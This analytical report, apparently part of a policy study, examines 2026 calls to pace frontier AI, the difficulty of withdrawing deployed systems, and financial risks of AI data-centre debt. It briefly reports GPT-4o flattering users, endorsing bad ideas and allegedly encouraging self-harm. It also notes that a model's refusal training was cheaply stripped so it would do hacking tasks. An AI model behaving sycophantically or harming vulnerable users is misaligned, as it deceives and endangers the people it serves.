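During 2026 the companies increasingly asked for slowdowns that none of them could achieve alone. In June Anthropic published *When AI Builds Itself*, about AI systems that improve themselves. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described it as including a call for a global pause in AI development. In July the leading companies signed a joint letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability without halting it, and Axios noted that the companies had chosen it as a more "anodyne" word.

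In his September essay, Amodei explained why he had changed his mind. When people first called for a pause in 2023, he had asked what anyone would do with the extra time. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world, so studying them to prevent the dangers of AI was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. By 2026, researchers could learn a great deal from the models they had. AI was also helping to build its successors, and progress had become much faster. He thought one or two extra years, used well, could greatly reduce the danger.

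He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order. First, independent evaluators would work inside each company with the same kind of access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its rivals did, and by November independent evaluators had begun work there. This step makes the others more believable, because a company is more willing to slow down if it can check that its competitors are doing the same.

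The second step is legally risky, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. Amodei said that some forms of coordination would need government support, and TechSpot reported in September that Altman's support for Amodei's call had already helped prompt an antitrust lawsuit. Altman had told OpenAI's staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, though agreement could be difficult. President Trump was not offering help at that point, and told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that those who wanted it to were trying to stop America's progress against China.

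Karnofsky's reasons for loosening Anthropic's policy are also reasons to doubt that pacing will work. He thought it implausible that other developers would match Anthropic's restraint, so he did not regard the race as a coordination problem. If he is right, removing legal barriers will not be enough, because some companies will prefer to race even when their rivals offer to stop. But he was writing before the summer's incidents, and by September the heads of both leading American companies were calling for a slowdown. Their statements show that they would like to slow down together, or at least to be seen to want it, but not that either would give up a lead to do so. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October, promised detailed proposals on pacing "soon".

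In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a possible law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement and include measures to pace the frontier. Amodei again ruled out a general pause, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI's benefits were great, and that it could be built safely. He added in brackets that if Anthropic ever came to believe differently, "we would stop".

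These statements are compatible, since one company can stop even if it cannot make the whole world stop. But the bracketed promise is a very weak if-then commitment. It depends on what Anthropic's leaders come to believe about their own life's work, whereas DuPont's "reputable evidence", though vague, at least referred to something outside the company. A dangerous model might not trigger the promise, because its makers could conclude that the next one would be safer. By Amodei's own reasoning, stopping alone would also leave AI development to developers he trusts less. Anthropic would then have the same reasons not to stop that Karnofsky gave for not promising to pause.

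## Taking AI systems out of use

ChatGPT kept running while OpenAI paused training in September 2026, so customers lost nothing they already used. Withdrawing a system in use is harder, because someone has to do its work another way. Companies and governments have tried it several times since 2025. The difficulty depended mostly on what could replace the system and who held copies of it.

### Waymo leaves the freeways

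Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, runs driverless taxis in 15 American metropolitan areas. By autumn 2026 it was carrying passengers on freeways in five of them. On 5 November three of its cars drove into a construction zone on a Californian freeway, and the next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). Waymo suspended freeway rides the same day, including in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the ban did not apply.

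Waymo was able to withdraw its passenger service from freeways quickly because it controls its own fleet and passengers had alternatives. The cars still took them along city streets, and anyone in a hurry could call a taxi with a human driver. Waymo also kept testing on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel. The main drawbacks were probably slower journeys and lost fares.

Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that Waymo had already taken its cars off freeways once in 2026 before California banned them. The department noted that cars kept entering construction zones despite an earlier restriction and the corrective steps Waymo took after similar incidents on 18 May, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). Waymo had left the freeways easily, but it returned before it had properly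 fixed the fault. The ban will stay in place until the company shows that its corrections work.

The fallback also depends on enough human drivers remaining. In a city where driverless cars had put most taxi drivers out of work, a ban on all driverless cars would leave many people without a ride.

### GPT-4o comes back

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed its predecessor, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT the same day, without notice. Many users were furious. Some had built their work around the older model, and others said they had lost a friend. Within about a day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that paying users would get GPT-4o back, and he later admitted that suddenly removing models people relied on had been a mistake.

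OpenAI tried again in 2026, announcing on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day. ChatGPT had around 800 million weekly users, so this could have meant several hundred thousand people. Some of them protested, but OpenAI did not reverse its decision. By then, most users had had six months to get used to newer models, which OpenAI had also made warmer in tone.

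OpenAI's first attempt to retire GPT-4o was meant to simplify its product, so it doesn't show how the company would have responded to a serious warning sign. But there were some warnings about the model. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update within days because it made GPT-4o flatter users and endorse bad ideas. Later that year several lawsuits alleged that GPT-4o had encouraged suicidal people to harm themselves. Some users were so unwilling to lose the model because of the same agreeable manner that worried critics.

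This is one way that a model's danger can be linked to the difficulty of withdrawing it. A company that had only retired models nobody was fond of would overestimate how easily it could retire the model that most needed retiring. OpenAI never lost the ability to remove GPT-4o, though. It restored the model because customers were unhappy, and it might have refused if the evidence of harm had been stronger.

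### The Pentagon removes Claude

The American government's dependence was much deeper when it tried to stop using Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). From March 2025 the Pentagon had a special version called Claude Gov, and contractors built Claude into products they sold to the government. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

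That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of its models. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It did not think Claude was reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and it argued that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
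| 24 February | Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, gives Anthropic three days to accept. |
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses. |
| 27 February | President Trump orders all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products immediately, but allows the Pentagon and similar users six months. |
| 5 March | The Pentagon's chief information officer orders the removal of Anthropic's products from all its systems within 180 days, which means by 1 September. |
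| 27 August | A federal court in California rules that the government's measures were unlawful retaliation. |
| 25 September | A federal appeals court in Washington upholds the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under a different law. |

Civilian agencies quickly began to drop Anthropic's models. The agency that buys technology for the government suspended them on the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury had removed them by the end of the following week. Some agencies acted before they knew what would break. On 2 March the health department was still telling staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". The agency responsible for nuclear weapons told its teams to pause projects that used Claude.

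The Pentagon took much longer, between seven and eight months. In June it was still testing possible replacements from OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Ten days after the deadline, officials expected to move the last classified work off Claude by October, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). The removal was completed more than a month late, and Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026) reported that nobody had explained the delay.

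It is hard to say how disruptive the change was. Shyam Sankar, the technology chief of the defence contractor Palantir, said that it had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Palantir sells software to the Pentagon and would not want to suggest that its customers had suffered. Still, a severe disruption would have been difficult to keep quiet for months while the two sides fought in court.

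The appeals court ruled 2–1 against Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as finding "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a security risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web.

The ban that survived is narrower than the one Hegseth announced in February, when he said no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Government lawyers later told the California court that contractors could use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. Under the designation at issue there, contractors could even use it to write software for a national security system, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. In April, weeks after the order to remove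 Claude, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was starting to use Anthropic's new model Mythos, according to news reports cited by the California court.

The government missed its deadline even though it had unusually good conditions for leaving. The president had ordered it to leave, and at least three other companies could supply similar models. A department that was less determined, or had no other supplier, would probably have taken longer.

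The Pentagon also never gave up language models. It replaced one company's model with others, much as Germany replaced most of its Russian gas with gas from elsewhere. The government conceded in court that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. If the Pentagon had dropped Claude because of a danger common to all such models, the replacements would have shared it, and the Pentagon would have had to go back to working as it did before 2024. Many of its staff would still have remembered how in 2026, but fewer will each year.

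The case also showed that once Anthropic has delivered a model to the Pentagon's systems, it cannot alter the model, shut it down or see how people use it. A developer that discovered a dangerous flaw in such a model could only warn the customer and offer help.

### Chinese models in American companies

A model is easier to remove when people know where it is. Many American companies use Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and a select committee on China published a joint report on this practice. According to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, the committees warned in the report that removing the models later would take several years and cost taxpayers billions.

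The two chairmen's foreword supports a weaker claim, that replacing AI models "can take months of work". The years and the billions refer to telecommunications equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Another congressional committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later paid $5 billion to replace it. The chairmen also wrote that waiting five years could lead to another expensive replacement programme, in a passage quoted by Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). That passage may explain how the longer estimate got into the news.

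The best evidence on timing came from DoorDash, a food delivery company. It had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models, each of which had cost at least $5,000 to run. DoorDash told the committees it might need up to six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system, but could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. Unlike the German companies that relied on Russian gas, DoorDash had reason to play down its dependence, because the investigators suspected it of relying too much on China. Even so, its answer is consistent with the government's removal of Claude, which took days at several civilian agencies and months at the Pentagon.

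Other companies have changed models completely. Fortune (2026) relays a report that the startup Lindy dropped Anthropic's tools in favour of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Switching from a Chinese model to an American one may be harder. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that the highest-ranked American open-weight model was tenth in a ranking the committees consulted, behind six Chinese ones. A company that made this switch would have to accept a weaker model if it wanted to keep running its own, or else pay for access to a model it could not control.

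The committees had a stronger argument about the difficulty of finding the models. Someone can download a model, adapt it, rename it and sell it inside another product. Chinese models made up 41 percent of the past year's downloads on the leading site for open models. Airbnb and DoorDash had never paid a Chinese developer, so their financial records would not have shown which models they used. Anysphere built the main model in its coding tool Cursor on one from China's Moonshot AI, and the public learned this only because an outside developer recognised it. The chairmen proposed an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside each product. This would make it much quicker to withdraw a model later, for any reason.

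If the government banned all these models at once, companies would also compete with each other for replacements. Airbnb alone uses Chinese models for about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day and to summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls. Much of this work would move to the same few American suppliers, which do not always have spare capacity, as when OpenAI closed its $200 plan to new subscribers. DoorDash's six-month estimate is for a company that switches while most others keep their current models.

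### Weights that nobody can recall

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot delete the copies that others have downloaded, though users can delete their own. In April 2024 a team at Microsoft released an open-weight language model called WizardLM-2 and took it down within about a day. The team said it had accidentally skipped a test for toxic output that Microsoft required before any release. By then people had downloaded the model, and they soon posted copies on Hugging Face, as the licence allowed.

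WizardLM-2 was not known to be dangerous, so nobody had much reason to help Microsoft remove it. Hosting sites would probably cooperate more if a model could help people make weapons, and they could take down public copies. Because the largest models need expensive hardware, governments could also order the companies that rent it out not to run them. These measures would stop most ordinary users, but not someone who had already saved the weights and had the computers to run them. A person planning an attack is more likely than most to have both.

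Undoing the training that makes a published model refuse dangerous requests is also cheap. The House committees cited an assessment of the newest model from Zhipu, a Chinese company. The model can carry out complex hacking tasks by itself, and testers cut its refusal rate from roughly 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent for about $4,400. The chairmen also pointed to South Korea, where an attacker broke into several large banks in the autumn of 2026, reportedly with a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

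Some of the danger from an old model fades over time, because defenders can use newer and stronger models to find and repair the flaws it could exploit. This works reasonably well for software but much less well for biological weapons, because defenders can't patch human bodies the way they patch software.

Open weights also protect users. A company that has downloaded a model can keep running it if the developer raises its prices, goes bankrupt or quarrels with the company's government. If GPT-4o's weights had been open, its admirers could have kept using it without OpenAI's permission. But this also means that no supplier can withdraw the model for safety reasons. Since the release can't be undone, anyone who publishes weights has to weigh these two effects beforehand.

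### Dependence that nobody decides on

In each of these cases somebody decided to withdraw a particular system. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a kind of dependence in which that decision may never arise. It starts by observing that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people's participation. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. People can therefore put pressure on these institutions by quitting, striking or refusing to cooperate.

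If AI does more of the work, institutions will need people less, and this pressure will weaken. Each replacement can be sensible for whoever makes it. A company that automates its customer service has lower costs than one that doesn't, and a government that automates its offices can serve citizens faster. This can happen without any AI system being hostile or anyone choosing the result. The effects also spread, for example when companies that have grown rich from AI use their money to influence the laws that govern it.

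Such a process would damage the option to change course by raising switching costs and weakening the people who might want to switch. It also offers no obvious trigger for an if-then commitment, since no single replacement looks like the one that went too far. Giving up AI would be a reinforcing exit in one respect, because a company that did so alone would lose business to competitors that kept it.

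The argument assumes that AI will be able to do most human work more cheaply than people can, and that voters will not use their power while they still have it. In August 2025, consumers got OpenAI to reverse a decision in about a day, but they used their influence to keep an AI system in service.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, expect a much slower process. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish improvements in AI methods, which can be fast, from their adoption, which depends on how quickly people and organisations change. Factories took about 40 years to gain much from electricity because owners first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will also take decades to transform the economy, and that dangerous uses will spread especially slowly because of regulation and the consequences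 of mistakes. They want societies to become better able to absorb harm and recover from it. They also warn that restricting powerful AI to a few companies would make society more fragile, because everyone would depend on the same few systems.

The Pentagon's experience with Anthropic gives some support to both papers. The Pentagon took 18 months to vet the company for top secret work, which is consistent with institutions being cautious. But it first used Claude in 2024, and by 2026 it needed more than seven months to remove the model. Adoption that is slow by the AI industry's standards can still create a serious dependence in two years.

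A technology that spreads slowly can still be hard to give up. Electricity took decades to spread through factories, and no modern factory could do without it. But slow adoption allows time for warning signs to arrive before people depend on the technology too much. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI will spread slowly, people have a good chance of discovering its dangers while they can still live without it. Their argument is less reassuring about dangers that appear only once a system is in widespread use, as air pollution from cars did.

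### What cheaper switching can't replace

AI may make changing suppliers easier. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another. Claude, supervised by one engineer, rewrote about 535,000 lines of code in 11 days. Rewriting that much software by hand would normally take a team many months. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had bought Bun in 2025, so the project also advertised Claude, but people can examine the rewritten program.

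If companies can rewrite their software this cheaply, DoorDash's estimate of six months may soon be too high. Engineers can test whether a rewritten program does exactly what the old one did, but two language models never behave identically. A company that changes models therefore has to find out whether the new one makes different mistakes, and for embedded systems that may take longer than changing the code.

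The more important limit is that Sumner used AI to do the work. This kind of help makes it easier to switch AI suppliers, but a company that had to stop using AI altogether would not have it. The company would need people who could do the work themselves, and it might have stopped employing them because AI was doing the work so well.

There is some evidence that people lose skills quickly after they start working with AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma 28.4 percent of the time in the three months before the centres introduced it, and 22.4 percent of the time in the three months afterwards. The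 study was not a randomised trial, and the patients may have differed between the two periods. But if the effect is real, switching off the AI would for a while leave patients worse off than if the centres had never installed it.

Staff who are still at a company can regain lost skills with practice, but replacing staff who have left takes longer. Suppose a company has 200 people answering customer calls. An AI system takes over 80 percent of the calls, and the company keeps 40 of the staff. If it then has to switch the system off, it needs 160 more people. It can recruit 20 a month, so it will take eight months before it can answer every call again. It could cut this to five months by keeping 60 of the former staff in other jobs and giving them enough practice to return at short notice, but it would have to pay for their training every year without knowing whether it would ever need them.

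Klarna, a Swedish payments company, has partly reversed such a change. In 2024 it said its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive admitted that cutting costs had lowered the quality of service, and the company began hiring people again. Because it kept the assistant, it needed only a modest number of recruits, and plenty of experienced agents were available. If a shared warning sign made every company switch off its assistant in the same month, they would all compete to hire the same people.

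## What a sudden slowdown would do to AI's lenders and investors

A company that stops training or using AI models still has to pay for the data centres it has promised to rent. The builders of those data centres have borrowed against the promised rent, and their lenders include pension funds and insurers. A sudden halt could therefore cause losses for people who have never bought a share in an AI company. The size of the losses would depend mostly on whether existing models could keep earning money.

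### How companies pay for data centres

Until recently, the largest technology companies built data centres mainly with cash from their businesses. In *Nervous Lenders Are Safe Lenders* (2026), the economist Jason Furman describes how this changed. Capital spending by the five biggest AI spenders used up about half of the cash their businesses generated in 2024 and 95 percent over the latest four quarters. New borrowing paid for about 9 percent of their capital spending in 2024 and about a third in the year to mid-2026.

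Much of this borrowing is in ordinary bonds. *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026) summarises the Federal Reserve's November financial stability report, which estimated that borrowing for advanced computing had grown from under 6 percent of new bonds from financially strong companies in 2023 to about 31 percent in 2026. Companies also use private credit, meaning loans from investment funds instead of banks, and few details of these loans become public.

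A technology company can also get a data centre without recording a debt. In March 2026 the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which does research for central banks, described the usual method and called it "shadow borrowing". Investors set up a separate company to own the data centre, put in some of their own money and borrow the rest. The technology company takes a minority stake, signs a long lease and may guarantee part of the data centre's value. The rent pays off the loan. Under American accounting rules, the lease does not count as a liability until the data centre is in use.

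Meta is paying for its Hyperion data centre in Louisiana this way. *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis* (Schmedders, 2026) reports that Meta owns 20 percent of the venture and funds run by Blue Owl Capital own the rest. The venture borrowed about $27 billion, roughly 90 percent of the project's value. Meta's leases can run until 2049, but it can leave every four years. If it does, the owners put the data centre up for sale, and Meta has to pay them any shortfall below an agreed minimum price.

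The European Central Bank (ECB) and the Federal Reserve both tried to add up such promises in November 2026.

| What they counted | Amount | Counted by |
|---|---|---|
| Debt issued for advanced computing in 2026, up to October | over $680 billion | Federal Reserve |
| Publicly traded debt outstanding for advanced computing, October | over $1.1 trillion | Federal Reserve |
| Debt on the balance sheets of seven technology companies, mid-2026 | over $800 billion | Federal Reserve |
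| Commitments of seven companies that do not appear as debt | over $3 trillion | Federal Reserve |
| Off-balance-sheet commitments of eight companies, mid-2026 | over $4 trillion | ECB |

These amounts overlap, so they cannot be added together to get a total. The ECB's eight companies include Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia, according to *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

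Four trillion dollars of commitments is also less alarming than the same amount of debt. A company that agrees to rent a data centre for 15 years at $1 billion a year has a commitment of $15 billion, but it pays only $1 billion in the first year and gets computing power in return. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) notes that AI companies have also made purchase and financing commitments to each other, so part of what one company owes is income that another expects. This reduces what the industry owes to outsiders, but one company's cutbacks quickly become another's lost sales.

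### How a pause could spread through the lenders

A pause would first lower expected earnings. If companies could not train more capable models, they would need fewer new data centres, and suppliers would cut their forecasts. Schmedders argues that lenders could suffer even if every big technology company kept paying its existing debts. Investors would mark down several apparently separate loans at once, because so many depend on the same few customers. For example, the rating agency S&P gave Meta a negative outlook and extended it to the bonds behind two of the company's data centres, Hyperion and one in Texas.

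The chips would then be worth less as security. Many builders pledge their chips to lenders, who can seize and sell them if the builder does not pay. Chipmakers often guarantee a minimum value for the pledged chips, according to 樊, and Nvidia has promised until 2032 to buy any unsold capacity from CoreWeave, a company that rents out Nvidia chips. These guarantees resemble the put options that portfolio insurers tried to imitate in 1987, but unlike the imitations, they have an actual seller. But a pause would hurt Nvidia's sales just as builders called on its guarantees.

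Builders would get into trouble when their loans came due or their customers left. One of CoreWeave's loans lasts about 24 months longer than the average customer contract behind it, so the lenders depend on CoreWeave finding new customers. Microsoft alone supplied about two-thirds of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025. Lenders who doubted that new customers would come could refuse to renew loans or demand much higher interest, and builders would have to sell chips or default. If many builders sold at once, they would be competing to sell the same kinds of chips to the same few buyers.

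Losses could reach banks indirectly. The ECB does not think euro-area banks have material direct exposure to a fall in AI assets, but it warns that they have strong links with investment funds and other lenders that do. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) puts the largest American banks' exposure to technology companies, data-centre developers, private credit funds and others involved in AI financing at close to $1 trillion. Much of that exposure is to highly profitable companies, and the likely losses are far smaller than the total. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, warned that the complexity of the financing could make it hard for investors to identify who bears the losses, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026). Lenders who cannot tell which borrowers are safe may temporarily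 stop lending to all of them.

### One loan under two kinds of halt

A pause in training new models would let existing models keep earning money, but a halt to their use would not. The loan below shows how much this difference matters. Its numbers are invented, except for the $1.12 in cash available for each dollar due, which matches an estimate for Hyperion that Schmedders cites.

A builder owes $80 million on a data centre full of chips. At 8 percent interest, it can repay the loan in five years at $20 million a year. Its customers pay $30 million a year in rent, with $12 million from companies training new models and $18 million from companies running existing ones. All of them can leave at short notice.

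| Millions of dollars a year | No halt | Halt to training | Halt to all use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | 30 | 18 | 0 |
| Running costs | 7.6 | 5 | 2 |
| Cash left for the lender | 22.4 | 13 | none |
| Payment due | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Time needed to repay | 5 years | almost 9 years | never |

If training stops, the builder is $7 million short each year and will default unless the lender gives it more time. But it can still pay $13 million a year, which would cover the first year's interest of $6.4 million and clear the whole debt in just under nine years. A lender who instead seized the data centre and sold it while many others were for sale might get only $40 million. The lender would recover more by waiting even if the chips earned nothing after five years, because five payments of $13 million are worth about $52 million today.

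If nobody may use the models either, more time does not help, because the builder has no income and the unpaid interest adds to the debt. The lender can sell the building, its grid connection and the idle chips for perhaps $20 million, and loses the other $60 million.

A backstop could therefore work well in the first case, because a central bank or another patient lender could cover the missing payments and expect to get most or all of its money back. In the second case, the lender would mainly be taking over someone else's loss. Borrowers and lenders could also prepare for the first case by agreeing to smaller payments during an official pause in training and a longer repayment period.

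Many customers cannot leave at short notice because they have promised to pay whether or not they use the chips, so they would bear the loss. Meta could keep paying rent from its advertising income, but a young AI company that relies on new investment might not be able to. A government order to halt might also release some customers from their contracts, depending on the wording.

### Why existing chips and models might gain value

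A pause could also help some of the companies it appears to threaten. A chip loses value largely because better chips arrive and newer models need them. If companies stopped training larger models, the chips they already had might stay useful longer, which would make the nine-year repayment in the example more plausible. Existing models would also stay competitive longer, and their owners would save the cost of training replacements. DuPont's manager made a similar point about CFCs when he said companies make money at the end of a product's life.

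Companies that stopped training would have spare chips, which they could use to serve more customers. The rush that led OpenAI to close its $200 plan to new subscribers suggests demand for this. In the example, the builder could make its full payments during a training halt if it rented the idle chips to new customers at 80 percent of the old rent. But rents might fall by more than 20 percent if every builder offered idle chips at once.

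Share prices could fall even if profits rose, because investors who had paid for ten years of rapid growth would get steady income instead. Builders with half-finished data centres would be in the most danger, since they would have debts to repay but no rent coming in. Lenders might worry about them even before a pause, because the boom already depends on very optimistic forecasts. Schmedders cites an estimate by the research company Gartner that AI revenue up to 2030 will fall $4.9 trillion short of what data-centre owners need to cover their costs and earn a decent return.

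### Furman's case against another 2008

The BIS covered the AI investment boom in part of its *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026). *The BIS warns an AI bust could hit credit markets* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the BIS compared the possible damage to credit markets with that of the 2008 financial crisis. *The debt financing of AI and its implications for financial stability* (Puga, 2026), by six ECB economists, lists similarities between that period and today, including hidden debts, loans that outlast what they paid for, and heavy borrowing outside the banks. It also describes circular financing, in which a chipmaker lends to or invests in a company that then buys its chips, so the chipmaker's own money accounts for part of the rise in its sales.

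Furman accepts that investors could lose a great deal, but he thinks a crisis like 2008 is unlikely. In his view, the bursting of the American housing bubble would have caused only a nasty fall in construction if lenders had not turned mortgages into securities that almost everyone considered completely safe. Financial firms used these securities as collateral for overnight loans, and the firms holding the risky ones had assets worth 30 to 40 times their own capital or more. At 30 times, a fall of just over 3 percent in asset values wipes a firm out. Many of the funds that now make private loans owe about one dollar for every dollar of their own capital, so their assets would have to lose half their value to wipe them out. They also rely much less on money that lenders can withdraw overnight.

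Others support parts of this argument. Slok (2026) observes that pension funds and insurers, which can wait many years for their money, are financing much more of this boom than of earlier ones. The Financial Times' *ECB says private-credit fuelled AI boom poses risk to financial system* describes an ECB simulation of a severe global shock to private credit. Direct losses at euro area financial institutions were limited, but insurers and pension funds could lose more if the prices of shares and other risky debts fell too. In *Financing the AI boom* (January 2026), Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees had judged the risks to financial stability moderate.

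Furman finds it most reassuring that everyone is so nervous, because people who expect losses charge for the risk and avoid plans that depend on getting their money back. CoreWeave's unsecured bonds yielded about 15 percent in November, and insurance against its default cost about 12 percent of the insured amount each year. The same insurance for Oracle, which borrows heavily to build data centres for OpenAI, cost about 3 percent, roughly four times as much as a year earlier. *美联储金融稳定报告预警AI相关风险* (赵, 2026) reports that 87 percent of respondents to a Federal Reserve survey named AI as an important risk to American financial stability over the next 12 to 18 months.

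The figure in the same survey was 50 percent in May, which means much of the nervousness is recent. CoreWeave sold those bonds at an interest rate of 9.6 percent, so the first buyers accepted far less compensation for the risk than investors demanded in November. Those buyers have already lost money on paper, and lenders gain no protection from becoming nervous after they have lent.

Nervous lenders are also the quickest to refuse new loans. Furman's argument is about the financial system as a whole, which can survive the failure of many data-centre builders. That is little help to a builder that has to renew its loan a month after a pause begins. Some builders have more time, because a rising share of the financing is long-term debt (Eren 2026, *Building AI on credit*).

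Another invented example suggests how well Furman's argument would hold up in a halt. Suppose a fund has borrowed a dollar for every dollar its investors put in, and has a fifth of its assets in loans like the one above. In a halt to all use, each loan loses three-quarters of its value, so the fund loses 15 percent of its assets. Its investors lose 30 percent of their money, but its lenders are still repaid in full. In a halt to training, the fund might lose nothing if it waited. Waiting is harder if investors want their money immediately, and 樊 reports that some funds of this kind were already limiting withdrawals in November. Such limits trap investors, as trading halts do on a stock exchange, but they also keep the fund from having to sell its loans in a hurry.

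Furman is probably right about a pause in training, which would leave some income to support most loans. A halt to the use of AI would be much harder for lenders and investors to withstand. The losses in the example stay bearable because only a fifth of the fund's money is in AI and its other loans keep their value. Furman himself says the risks are growing as the companies borrow more.

### What markets did in 2026

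Companies supplying the AI boom lost $4.2 trillion in stock market value between June and mid-November 2026. Both of OpenAI's pauses and Amodei's call for slower progress came in those months, but so did other bad news. Central banks were raising interest rates, which makes distant profits worth less today. Technology companies were also selling enormous quantities of bonds. The bond investor Pimco had cut its holdings of Meta and Oracle data-centre debt by about half by late October, and bond prices later fell because of the new supply. Blaming the pauses for any of these losses would require evidence that prices moved when the pauses were announced and that no other news explained the change.

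Investors also had little reason to expect the calls for restraint to reduce anyone's revenue soon. rahulxyz (2026) complained in late September, in *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*, that the companies had released several more capable models after agreeing to pace themselves. OpenAI had also kept selling its existing models during its short September pause. Even a completely calm market would therefore have been little evidence of how investors would react to a year-long halt.

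The sharpest fall had a different cause, Jensen Huang's resignation as head of Nvidia on 12 November after reports of extramarital affairs. Nvidia's shares dropped roughly 14 percent before recovering part of the loss (Revell, *Nvidia loses its 'Godfather of AI' and now faces first big test*, 2026). The company lost about $800 billion in value that week (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Shares Tumble 13% After CEO Jensen Huang Resigns*, 2026). By 20 November its shares had fallen more than 29 percent since the end of October, despite strong results (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Selloff Deepens as CEO Exit Raises Questions Over AI Spending*, 2026). AI shares rallied at the end of the month.

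### Would governments allow a pause, and would the money come back?

Many people predict that governments would never allow a pause because it would crash the markets. Governments would certainly have a lot to lose. Columbia Business School's *The data center dilemma* reports that by late 2025 investment in AI infrastructure accounted for nearly all American economic growth, and quotes the finance professor Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh as saying that without data centres the country would "basically be in a recession".

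This probably exaggerates what a pause would cost, since some of the workers, money and electricity would find other uses, and some construction would continue even if training stopped. Furman also found earlier that American households had not increased their spending much as share prices rose, so they would not have to cut it dramatically if prices fell. Governments accept large economic losses when they are frightened enough. In 2020 many closed shops, schools and restaurants to slow a pandemic, and borrowed heavily to support the people affected. President Trump gave competition with China as his reason for refusing to slow AI in September 2026.

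The financial stakes are more likely to delay a pause than to rule it out. Officials who expect a market crash will want stronger evidence of danger before they act, and will listen more readily to anyone who says the evidence is weak. They will also prefer to halt training rather than use. The pressure to delay grows with the debt. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* that the seven companies' off-balance-sheet commitments have been growing faster than their recorded debt. A pause that lenders could bear in 2026 could cost them considerably more two years later.

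The opposite worry is that a pause would be impossible to undo. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, argues that AI progress depends on steadily cheaper computing and growing investment. It says that investment relies on momentum and will be hard to restart once it stops, so a pause "probably equals an AI winter", a long period of little funding or interest. The post treats this as a disaster, on the grounds that never building superintelligence is worse than a moderate risk of extinction. As evidence that investors frighten easily, it cites the "Jensen Huang crisis", the fall in Nvidia's shares after Huang resigned.

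That episode supports the claim that AI share prices are fragile. If a scandal about one executive can remove $800 billion in a week, a pause could plausibly remove more. But it is weak evidence that investors would stay away, since AI shares were rising again within weeks. Share prices are also a poor measure of investment, because Nvidia's market value can fall by a quarter while its customers keep ordering the same number of chips.

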